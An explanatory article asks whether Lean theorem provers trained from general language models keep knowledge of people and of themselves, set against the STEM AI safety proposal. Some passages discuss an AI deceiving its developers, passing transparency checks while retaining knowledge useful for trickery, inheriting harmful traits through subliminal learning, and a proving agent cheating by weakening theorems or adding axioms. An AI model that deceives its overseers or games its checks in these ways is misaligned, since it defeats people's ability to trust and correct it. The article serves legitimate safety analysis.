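# What AI theorem provers keep from general language models: knowledge of people and of themselves

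## Theorem provers, base models and the STEM AI proposal

A theorem prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. The term once referred mostly to hand-built search programs. In the 2020s researchers began to build provers from language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Most of these networks were trained on web pages, books and forum threads before they learned to write formal proofs. People in that text argue, joke, change their minds and lie to one another, so a network has to learn a good deal about how people behave to predict it well.

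*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system that would solve problems in science, engineering or mathematics without modelling human beings at all. Today's provers solve such problems, but most of their developers started from a general language model. How closely a finished prover resembles the proposal depends on how much of that model's knowledge remains after the mathematical training.

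### Lean and its verdict

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a machine can write down a mathematical statement together with a proof. It is also the program that checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Here is a complete theorem in two lines:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The top line states the claim that, for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. The line below proves it. The expression h.2 picks out the second half of h, which proves q, and h.1 picks out the first half, which proves p. The angle brackets join them in the order the claim requires. If someone swaps h.1 and h.2, a proof of p stands where a proof of q should be, and Lean rejects the whole proof even though a human reader would see what the author meant.

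Serious proofs can run to hundreds of lines and draw on a large library of earlier results, but a small core program, the kernel, still checks every inference in the same way, and the proof either passes or fails.

This makes Lean's proof check a convenient training reward. A developer can automatically give a prover one point for each proof that passes and nothing for the rest, so a persuasive but wrong proof earns nothing. However, Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof with only a warning, so developers have to screen for it. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement captures the intended theorem. Still, the score does not depend on anyone's approval. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Kumar and Garrabrant that Hubinger cites, gives theorem proving as an example of a complex task that can be specified independently of human beings. That claim is about the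 task and does not cover the text from which a prover learns it.

### From base model to prover

A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first, broad stage of training, developers adjust the model's billions of numerical weights to improve these predictions. The base model is the general language model from which a prover's training starts. Some developers start with a model that has only been pretrained, while others use one that has also been trained as a chat assistant, often with examples in which the assistant gives its name and maker.

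Continued pretraining is further next-word training on a narrower body of text, such as mathematics papers, textbooks and Lean code for a prover. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, such as finished proofs of stated theorems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, Lean checks them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the accepted ones. Many provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language before the answer. In it, the model might try a small case or sketch a plan for the formal proof.

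This training changes weights that already encode the earlier reading, in whatever direction improves the mathematics. No step is meant to delete anything, and nothing directly pushes the training to remove knowledge of people that neither helps nor hinders a proof. That knowledge may still suffer, because the same weights can serve several purposes, and a change that helps with algebra can damage something else. Researchers call this loss forgetting. Its extent has to be measured, since it cannot be determined from the training recipe alone.

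### What Hubinger proposed

Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. His paper compares eleven routes to safe advanced AI. For each, he asks whether we would want a model to pursue the training objective, whether the trained model would pursue it, and whether the approach could compete with others in cost and usefulness.

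The STEM AI proposal is about two pages long. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems. They would also use transparency tools, which are meant to reveal what a network's internal activity represents, to ensure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". The sandbox is the technical subject matter, and "thinking" may simply mean internal computation about a topic. The main reason given for the proposal is that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be far less able to trick us.

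Hubinger mentions theorem proving, along with protein folding, as an area where machine learning had already made significant progress, so provers are a fair test case for the proposal. They may also be the purest one, because protein folding concerns the physical world, while a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on the existence of people or the planet.

His wording runs together some things that can come apart. The training requirement is about data. The sandbox check is about what goes on inside the model. The worry about trickery is about what the model knows, since the comparison he draws is with a model that "possessed complex models of human behavior". If developers trained a network from scratch on equations, these would probably stand or fall together. A network that read the internet first and the equations later may have narrow thoughts and broad knowledge at the same time.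 (Hubinger had a doubt of his own about the sandbox check, namely that a model which stays inside its sandbox could still create other models that do not.)

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is significantly less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. They also thought that choosing whether to model humans is like setting a configuration bit, which designers should probably do early. In a prover that starts from a general language model, that choice was made before the specialised mathematical training began.

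### Where the no-self-model condition comes from

Hubinger's section on STEM AI does not separately require that the system have no model of itself, though this would be a natural addition if a safe system should have no model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, whose essay is about models of human preferences, thinking and behaviour, do not require it either. Under Hubinger's proposal, a working check ought still to catch reasoning about a prover's weights, servers and training history, because these lie outside a mathematical sandbox.

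Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands physical things and machinery well, but whose designers limit how closely it can model human minds "(or possibly its own mind)". The description includes the self-model only tentatively, and would limit its detail rather than exclude it. In December 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used such a genie in *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) to illustrate the general notion of an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality. He added that nobody had investigated how to build one that would remain stable when it reflects on itself. He also saw an obvious difficulty in the way most facts are linked to others.

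A later list of safety principles is closer to the idea of a sandbox than to a ban on self-knowledge. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list from a long work of fiction, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* attributes to Yudkowsky. (Corrigibility is, roughly, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off.) Under "Domaining", the system should work out only what it needs to know for its task and try to keep separate fields of thought apart. While it designs a molecular tool, for instance, it should not also reason about its operators. Under "Behaviorism", it should not model *other* minds in accurate detail. One could infer a ban on self-knowledge from domaining, on the ground that a prover has no need to know who made it, but the list does not spell this out.

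*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an online essay older than Hubinger's paper, states the condition most clearly. It proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project is using that supercomputer, and it may predict what the project will do next. But it will not conclude that it is the project, because its world-model represents nothing as itself. The essay argues that a system that does not know it is a computation running somewhere in the universe cannot manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself.

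In the discussion below the essay, one critic was fairly willing to grant that such a system would be safe but denied that anyone knew how to build it. A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world. Training for better predictions could therefore produce an unintended self-model, and the critic saw no way to tell in advance whether it would. The author conceded that one of the essay's examples was wrong and that the definitions needed work. The objection seems strong for a system that predicts events but is weaker for one that only proves theorems, since facts about its own servers will not help it prove a lemma. It applies more to a prover that starts from a general language model, because the base model has already had the broad kind of training that worried the critic.

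### Four conditions

The oracle in that essay would know an enormous amount about people, since its author suggests training it on all the data on the internet. It could satisfy the no-self-model condition perfectly and still be nothing like STEM AI. For this reason it helps to split the requirement into four conditions and to test each of them separately:

1. *Narrow training data.* All the material that shaped the system's weights came from the technical domain. The evidence is in the training records, including those of the base model.
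2. *No human model.* The system has no knowledge that lets it predict what people believe, want or will do. Questions about people can test this.
3. *No self-model.* The system has no knowledge about what it is, how its developers made it or what situation it is in. Questions about the system can test this, as long as the answers are more than a name it learned to repeat.
4. *No thought outside the domain during use.* While the system works on a theorem, its internal activity concerns the theorem and nothing else. Testing this requires transparency tools. Its chain of thought gives partial evidence.

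Training a system on narrow data makes it less likely to form a human model but does not rule one out. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. Mathematical prose contains much more. Textbook authors anticipate what will confuse a student, and programmers apologise in their comments for an ugly step. A model trained to predict such material may learn to represent the student and the programmer, if only faintly.

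A self-model could likewise exist in a system that knows nothing about people. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* counts any traditional reinforcement learning agent as self-aware because it has a special concept of its own actions. That standard is too loose to be very useful for provers, since a game-playing program may track which moves are its own without knowing that it is a neural network trained by a company.

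The last condition concerns thought during use. A mathematician who spends an hour thinking only about a lemma meets it as well as anyone could while she does so, but she still knows how to lie.

### Absent, dormant and in use

Her case shows why we need to ask whether a piece of knowledge is absent, dormant or in use, not just whether a system "has" it. Knowledge is absent when the weights do not contain it, so neither prompting nor brief retraining can bring it out. It is dormant when it no longer shows in the system's normal output but prompting or brief retraining would bring it back. It is in use when it affects the computation on the task at hand.

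One test is to ask a prover that normally writes only Lean code why a man might hide a letter from his wife. If it gives a sensible answer, the knowledge was dormant and a prompt was enough to recover it. If it replies with a garbled lemma, we learn little, because the mathematical training may have destroyed what the base model knew about marriages and secrets, or only the habit of answering such questions. To distinguish these cases, one can retrain the prover briefly on ordinary conversation and then ask about topics the new examples did not cover. A prover that kept the knowledge should recover quickly, even on those topics, while a network that never had it would have to learn each topic from the examples. A similar network without the earlier general training would make a good comparison, though one may not exist.

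It is harder to show whether a prover uses that knowledge. If its chain of thought contains the remark that whoever set the problem probably expects induction, that is a small piece of human modelling. If the remark is missing, we can conclude much less, because a chain of thought need not state everything that influences the answer.

The conditions on human models and self-models require that the system have neither. The condition on thought during use is weaker because it restricts only what the system thinks about while working, so dormant knowledge does not violate it. Both kinds of condition have some basis in Hubinger's two pages. His sandbox check concerns what the model is thinking, while his remark about trickery concerns what the model possesses, which includes dormant knowledge. A prover could pass the check on every theorem it sees and still have most of what it would need to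 deceive someone.

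## What each prover starts from and is trained on

DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover, three of the best-known open families of Lean provers, all descend from general language models. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained two provers of that name, one with about 7 billion weights (7B) and one with 671 billion (671B). *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) started from an earlier DeepSeek prover. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a successor to Goedel-Prover that also started from a Qwen model.

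| Prover | Starts from | Training stages | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (7B) | DeepSeekMath-Base | Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and Lean proofs, some with comments in ordinary language |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Bare Lean proofs, and a few hundred proofs joined to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning |
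| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Reasoning and proofs by the 671B prover, and bare Lean proofs |
| Goedel-Prover (7B) | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base | Supervised fine-tuning in eight rounds, with reinforcement learning in a variant | Lean translations of contest, exam and forum problems, with machine-written proofs |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8B) | Qwen3-8B, a chat-trained model | Expert iteration, reinforcement learning, averaging of model versions | Human-written and synthetic problems, proofs, and Lean's error messages |
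| Kimina-Prover Preview (72B) | Qwen2.5-72B | Fine-tuning on reconstructed reasoning, reinforcement learning | Blocks that mix ordinary-language reasoning with Lean code |

Expert iteration repeats supervised fine-tuning in rounds. The current prover attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve, Lean checks the attempts, and the developers add the accepted proofs to the training data for the next version. So other models, or earlier versions of the prover, wrote much of the "text" in the last column.

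### The 7B line and its general text

The smaller DeepSeek provers come from the longest chain of earlier models. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of a mathematical model, DeepSeekMath-Base, on mathematics and code, with an emphasis on formal languages such as Lean. This produced DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, which is also the starting point for two other provers in the table. The team then fine-tuned it on Lean proofs and applied reinforcement learning, using Lean to check the proofs. A larger DeepSeek model had added comments in ordinary language to part of the fine-tuning data, so that the prover learned to explain a step before writing it.

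DeepSeekMath-Base was itself a retrained coding model. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, trained it on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Mathematical web pages made up 56% of this text, code from GitHub 20%, research papers 10% and a collection of mathematical code 4%. The remaining 10%, or 50 billion tokens, was general web text in English and Chinese.

The provers descend from the second of two generations of coding model described in *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The team made this model, version 1.5, by retraining DeepSeek-LLM 7B, a general model already trained on 2 trillion tokens of broad English and Chinese text. The retraining used another 2 trillion tokens: 70% source code, 10% documentation and question-and-answer pages, 7% other text about code, 7% text about mathematics and 6% general text in the two languages. The paper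 also gives percentages for the first generation, which are easy to mistake for the provers' background. The team trained that model from scratch on 87% source code, 10% English text about code and 3% Chinese text unrelated to code, so its training included almost nothing about ordinary life in English.

The 7B line began with general training and kept receiving some general text while it specialised, about 170 billion tokens in total across the coding and mathematics stages. Every prover in this line therefore fails the narrow-data condition, even if its last stage of training contained no general text. Readers cannot tell this from the last stage alone, which is the part that a prover's paper describes in most detail.

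### The two Goedel provers

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, trained the first Goedel-Prover to turn a formal statement directly into a complete proof. They had many mathematics problems in ordinary language but few in Lean, so they built two translators from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a general coding model. They trained one on existing pairs of informal and formal statements, and the other on 170,000 pairs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial assistant, had written the Lean version. They then used another general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check whether each translation kept the meaning of the original.

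Most of the source problems came from Numina, a collection of 860,000 questions with answers. It includes olympiad problems, Chinese school exams, posts on a mathematics forum, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems in which people go shopping, share food and work out their wages. Translating the problems into Lean removes most of these people, since a formal statement needs the prices but not the shopper. Adding more problems from the forum and an existing Lean collection brought the team's total to 1.78 million formal statements.

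DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the version of DeepSeek's prover that had gone through reinforcement learning, wrote the first batch of proofs, with sixteen attempts at each statement. The team kept one accepted proof per statement and fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base on the collection. They repeated the cycle for eight rounds, each time with a new prover as the writer. In every round they went back to the untouched V1.5-Base and trained it afresh on the enlarged set of proofs. The finished prover is therefore only one fine-tuning run away from that model, and a single pass through the data took about twelve hours on four H100 processors. (On MiniF2F, a standard set of school and olympiad problems in Lean, it solved 57.6% with 32 attempts per problem, against 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL.)

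Goedel-Prover-V2 starts from a different model. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the team lists the 8B version as trained from Qwen3-8B, which was itself trained from Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen3-8B is the version trained to hold conversations, and the "Base" model is only pretrained. In the earlier Qwen2.5 series, Alibaba instead marked the conversational version with the suffix "Instruct".

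Since chat training often teaches a model its name and maker, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B probably had an assistant identity when its mathematical training began. We can't tell from its stated ancestry whether that identity survived. The ancestry is stated only for the 8B model, though the 32B version may well have a similar one. By contrast, Kimina's stated starting point is "Qwen2.5-72B", which under the older naming should mean the model before chat training, though people sometimes drop the suffix when they mean the chat version.

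The conference version of *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that once progress on human-written questions levelled off, the prover generated new, increasingly difficult questions for its own training. It also learned to revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages, a process that Hugging Face's *Goedel Prover V2 8B* page compares to the way people refine their work. The comparison is about procedure, since a system can respond to an error message about a type mismatch without any idea of how a person would feel on reading it. Finally, the team averaged the weights of several saved versions of the model because its answers had become less varied late in training.

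### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to plan

Ren and colleagues wanted the 671B prover to reason in ordinary language and also write complete proofs in Lean. None of their existing models could do both, so their recipe combines two kinds. DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, could explain how a proof should go, but models of that kind have trouble writing complete Lean proofs. The team's small specialised provers could write Lean but were weaker at finding a plan for a hard problem.

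It begins with a formal theorem and a prompt to DeepSeek-V3. The model first analyses the problem in ordinary language, then breaks the proof into smaller claims and writes each claim in Lean, with "sorry" where its proof should stand. Here is an invented example of such a sketch, much simpler than the real ones:

```lean
theorem toy (n : ℕ) (h : 3 < n) : 9 < n ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : 4 ≤ n := by sorry
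  have h2 : 16 ≤ n ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each line that starts with "have" states an intermediate claim. The last line derives the theorem from h2 by simple arithmetic, so only the two gaps remain. A 7B prover treats each gap as a separate small theorem. It may assume h1 when proving h2, because h1 comes earlier in the sketch. If it fills both gaps, a program can insert the two proofs into the sketch to produce a complete proof.

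The team took problems that the 7B prover could not solve whole but whose pieces it could solve separately. For each problem, they joined the complete Lean proof to the reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 had written at the start. This produced only hundreds of examples, each of which begins with a general model's reasoning about how to approach the problem and ends with a proof that Lean accepts.

DeepSeek then used supervised fine-tuning to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base into a prover. This is the general pretrained model that DeepSeek had also given chat training to make the DeepSeek-V3 assistant. The prover's training text combined the small set of joined examples with Lean proofs from expert iteration that had no explanation before them. Each kind has its own prompt, and the finished prover can work in either mode.

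The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each iteration, the model wrote 32 attempted proofs for each of 256 problems. An attempt earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the 32 attempts at each problem and makes the model more likely to produce proofs like the better ones. It can't learn from a problem if all 32 attempts get the same score, so the team selected problems that the model could solve some of the time.

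The model often wrote a plan in prose and then a proof with a different structure, so early in the training the team added a second reward for consistency, which penalised proofs that left out the lemmas in the plan. This reward did not depend on whether the prose was right or on what else it contained.

The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base. The team extended the base model's context length to 32,768 tokens and fine-tuned it on what the 671B version had written during reinforcement learning, along with bare proofs from expert iteration. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on the 7B model.

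The ordinary-language reasoning was worth its length. With 32 attempts per problem, the 671B prover solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems when it reasoned first and 73.8% when it wrote only Lean. Reasoning first increased the average output from about 760 tokens to about 6,750. Even in the Lean-only mode, the model often included short English remarks in the code, though it had not been prompted to explain itself. The higher solve rate gives developers a good reason to keep a prover fluent in ordinary language, or at least in the part of it that mathematicians use.

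### Reasoning that sounds human

Ren and colleagues print a full answer by the finished 671B prover to a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find all whole numbers 1 < p < q < r for which (p−1)(q−1)(r−1) divides pqr−1. Before writing any serious Lean code, the model works through several pages of algebra. After one claim it writes, "But we can do better." Midway through an expansion it breaks off with "Wait, no. It is easier to write" and restarts the line. Later it rejects a case, then goes back because it used the wrong equation.

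This is the model's output, not a sample of its training data. But the 7B prover learned from output that the 671B model produced during training, so the smaller model's training data very probably included very similar prose. Without the Lean code at the end, a reader might take the passage for a student thinking aloud.

The "we" is weak evidence of anything, since mathematicians write "we" even when working alone. Whether it reflects a model's knowledge of itself is a separate question. The false starts are more interesting because a textbook would have removed them. A model that produces them has learned the form of a record someone keeps while working.

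Some of the mathematics in the trace is wrong. In one case the model writes that (3q−6)(4r−8) equals −47, although the equation it has just derived makes the product 20. The conclusion still holds, because the product must be at least 72, which rules out both values. Lean doesn't detect the error because it checks only the code. The reward affects the prose only indirectly, through the proof that follows, so if the final proof passes, training cannot directly remove a false equation, a chatty remark or a guess about what the problem-setter had in mind.

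Wang and colleagues explicitly aimed for human-style reasoning in Kimina-Prover. They describe a "formal reasoning pattern" that lets the model emulate human problem-solving strategies in Lean. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as alternating between blocks of informal reasoning and snippets of Lean. Numina, the group behind the problem collection, developed the prover with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chat models. The prover's reinforcement learning builds on the pipeline for Kimi k1.5, according to the abstract of an HKUST talk, *Kimina-Prover*. The speaker also describes the prover's reasoning as human-like.

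The Kimina team made its starting examples for this pattern in the opposite order from DeepSeek. According to Ren and colleagues, the team first collected complete formal proofs together with informal versions of them. General-purpose reasoning models, given these proofs, then wrote natural-looking thoughts that might have led from the problem to the proof. DeepSeek-V3 had to write its plan before anyone knew whether the gaps in it could be proved.

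In the second kind of writing, the writer already has the solution but still asks "what could we try here?", as a teacher does when presenting a proof on a blackboard. To do this well, the writer has to imagine someone who doesn't yet know the answer and decide which idea would occur to her first. Kimina's examples plausibly contain somewhat more of this than DeepSeek's, but that is hard to test without comparing the two sets, and reinforcement learning later reshaped both provers' reasoning. In both recipes, though, the text used to train the prover to reason came from a general model, not from a mathematician or from Lean.

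### Subliminal learning

A prover can learn more from such text than its visible content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls. They had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out everything that was not a plain number sequence, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The researchers used the term "subliminal learning" for this effect, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that have no apparent connection with them.

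They also found the effect with more serious traits and more relevant data. A teacher that had learned to give harmful advice passed on some of this tendency through step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had removed wrong and suspicious answers. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that it depends on something in the weights the two models share, rather than on a hidden message that any reader could pick up.

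A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let the student have the starting weights, and let the teacher differ from them by a small change Δ, the change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix that records how the student's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this movement agrees with the teacher's, take the inner product of the two:

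Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the examples are about. If the two do not share a starting point, the teacher's outputs no longer differ from the student's by JΔ, so the argument fails. The argument also covers only small steps, so evidence about the long training of real models has to come from experiments.

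Some provers share a starting point with a model that wrote their training data. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, which was itself trained from that base model. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL wrote the first proofs for Goedel-Prover, and both descend from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base. The two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 have different starting points, since the 671B teacher comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base and the 7B student from the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base line. Kimina-Prover may share an ancestor with the models that wrote its reasoning, but Ren and colleagues do not name those models.

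In an unusual case, Ji and colleagues retrained the 7B versions of Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on roughly 7,000 examples built from the provers' own proofs, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten the failed ones. A model that learns from its own unaltered output has no teacher with different traits, and Claude, which rewrote the rest, belongs to a different model family.

The DeepSeek-V3 pair is the more worrying of the two real pairs for anyone who hopes that a prover's training text is purely mathematical. Its teacher is a chat assistant with a role and a manner that the student, a pretrained model, had not yet acquired. But the student saw only hundreds of examples, far fewer than in the owl experiment, and then had extensive reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The Goedel pair used a large amount of data, but its teacher was a specialised prover with much less of an assistant's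 character to pass on. Cloud and colleagues did not test theorem provers, and no published experiment seems to have looked for the effect in one, so it remains a possibility. In the DeepSeek-V3 pair, it may matter less than ordinary imitation, because learning from DeepSeek-V3's visible prose would carry over much of its manner without any hidden channel.

### General models as provers

By late 2025 some developers had begun to put general models back into the proving process. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) used Goedel-Prover-V2 to write proofs and GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, to break up theorems that were too hard for the prover. A general Qwen3 model checked whether a formal statement meant the same as the informal one.

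Several systems from 2026 use a general-purpose model for that job as well. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model with openly available weights, although several of its authors also worked on the original Goedel-Prover, a specialised model. It first writes a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem. A copy of the model with access to Lean then tries to prove each lemma. If it fails, it reports whether the lemma seems false or merely too hard, and the system revises the blueprint accordingly.

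With this procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proved 75.6% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition, for 294 dollars. Goedel-Prover-V2 had proved 13.0% with 184 attempts per problem. For the hardest problems, Chung and colleagues also gave the system a starting proof in ordinary language, written by DeepSeek-V4 models or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Writing this proof requires no knowledge of Lean.

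Numina-Lean-Agent takes a simpler approach, in which one general model reasons, calls Lean, searches the library of known results and tries again. Its developers originally used Claude Opus 4.5, and with that model it solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept the agent's standard prompts. This version proved 44 of 231 geometry statements in Lean, while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved none.

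That comparison is rough because the agent had two hours per problem and could consult Lean throughout, whereas the 8B prover had 32 attempts in its usual format. Geometry is also hard for general Lean provers. The result shows that the model inside a prover is now easy to replace, but not that mathematical retraining is useless or that it wouldn't have helped the larger model. Shen and colleagues tried different models in their own system, which proved 73 of the statements with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 175 with GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

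The clearest example so far is EasyProver, which Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without any fine-tuning, and it proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. The model can start copies of itself to pursue separate ideas, and on the hardest proofs it started more than 300 in one run. Each copy gets its own files and reports back to the copy that launched it.

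Because such an agent can edit files, it could cheat, for instance by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient axiom. Ganguly and colleagues therefore lock the statement before the search begins and have a separate program check the final file. These safeguards don't change the model's other knowledge, and the model has not been retrained on mathematics, which could have eroded that knowledge.

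## What the base models know about people and about themselves

In pretraining, a language model is given only text, but it predicts the next words better if it can infer what the writer wants, what she believes and whom she is addressing. For example, a complaint to a restaurant and an apology to a friend can both open with "I waited for an hour last night", but they continue differently because the writers want different things. Similarly, predicting a reply on a mathematics forum well often depends on identifying what the student has misunderstood.

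A model can learn about people at three levels. The shallowest is conversational habit, such as answering a question or thanking someone for help, which a model can pick up without understanding why people do it. The next is working out people's beliefs and motives and using them to predict what they will say or do. The most specific is knowledge of the particular people who train and check the system, including what they reward and what they tend to miss. A system needs to predict beliefs to trick a stranger, and it would also need this specific knowledge of its own developers to trick them reliably.

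### A false-belief question

Anna puts her passport in a desk drawer and leaves for work. While she is out, her brother Tom moves it to a suitcase. Where will Anna look for it this evening?

Psychologists have asked children questions like this for decades, most famously in the Sally-Anne task. The answer is the drawer. To reach it by reasoning, a model has to track that the passport is now in the suitcase and that only Tom saw the move. It also has to track separately where Anna thinks the passport is, and use that false belief to predict where she will look.

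Pretraining rewards this ability. Suppose the story continues, "That evening Anna went to fetch it from the". A model that tracks both places but not Anna's belief might give "drawer" and "suitcase" half the probability each. The loss on a word that received probability p is −log₂ p, so this model's loss on "drawer" is 1 bit. A model that tracks Anna's belief and gives "drawer" 90% has a loss of only about 0.15 bits. Novels, court reports and family quarrels contain many passages where tracking beliefs lowers the loss in this way, and training pushes the weights towards whatever lowers it.

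A model can also get the right answer without tracking Anna's beliefs, by choosing the place the story mentions first. Adding that Tom texted Anna about the move distinguishes the two methods, because Anna will now look in the suitcase, while the simpler rule still gives the drawer.

### Tests of social reasoning

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology, into more than 8,000 four-option questions in Chinese and English. Each of 22 models answered every question five times, with the options in different orders. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 got more than 80% right, while the Llama 2 models from 2023 got about half. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 72B model scored higher than the 7B model.

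The averages combine very different scores. Most scores for emotions, desires and figurative speech fell between 80% and 95%, but the median on questions about what another person perceives was about 20%. That is lower than random guessing would score, so the models probably favored certain wrong options systematically. As a human baseline, Tong and colleagues used the rate at which two expert annotators agreed on an answer, which was 100% on the perception tasks. This doesn't measure how ordinary people would score, but it makes ambiguous questions an unlikely explanation for the models' failures.

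The order of difficulty also differs from that for children. Qwen-7B-Chat, an early Qwen model, scored 5% on a task about other people's tastes in food, which children master very young, and 71% on one about hidden emotions, which they master much later. Tong and colleagues suggest that the models match patterns in language and do not develop an understanding of people as a child does.

A model may also have read stories similar to those in a fixed set. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a game in which two copies of a model, each given a profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In an invented example, one copy is a chef, the other is a pilot, and the list is "oven", "runway", "galley" and "house". If both know both professions, "galley" is the natural choice because it fits both. If the chef knows the pilot's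 profession but the pilot doesn't know the chef's, both should choose "runway". If neither knows the other's profession, only "house" makes sense. The instructions always state who knows what.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model, made nearly all the expected choices in the first two versions. When one player knew more than the other, most of the fourteen models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, succeeded only about 20–30% of the time. That is poor, though better than the roughly 6% of the time that two players choosing at random would both land on the expected word. The most common mistake was for the better-informed player to choose without accounting for the other player's lack of information about them. Rocca and colleagues compared the models with a rational player, and real people might well fall short of that standard too.

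DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model inside Goedel-Architect, is similarly uneven. *Jev-ToM* (2026), a comparison built around a different model, reports that V4-Flash scored 89.9% on social pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and 77.5% on emotions. On more than 4,000 questions about beliefs, it scored 55.3%, lower than the much older GPT-3.5.

This evidence gives some support to the objection that models exploit surface patterns. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports a similar suggestion from another study, that models may be able to solve the current tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mental states. But a model could still trick people by relying on such patterns, so Hubinger's worry about trickery depends less on how a model makes correct predictions than on whether they stay correct in unfamiliar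 situations.

A deceiver has to keep track of what the victim doesn't know, and the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models seem to be bad at this. Gemini's results show that not all models share this weakness. The evidence comes largely from chat-trained models, so we can't tell from it how much of the ability a purely pretrained model such as DeepSeek-V3-Base could show.

None of these tests covers knowledge of the particular people who train and check a model. A base model's training data very probably includes text about AI companies and how they evaluate their products. To form a picture of its own checkers from that text, the model would also have to connect the text with itself.

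### Four kinds of self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" covers several abilities, and for each of them there is a cheap way to get the right answer.

| Kind of self-knowledge | A question that asks for it | What else could produce a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stock name | Who made you? | One memorised sentence |
| Facts about being a language model | Do you have a body? | A phrase common in chatbot transcripts |
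| Recognition of being trained or tested | Is this message from a user or from a test? | The style of the message |
| Access to one's own tendencies | How often would you drop a correct answer if someone objected? | General knowledge of how chatbots behave |

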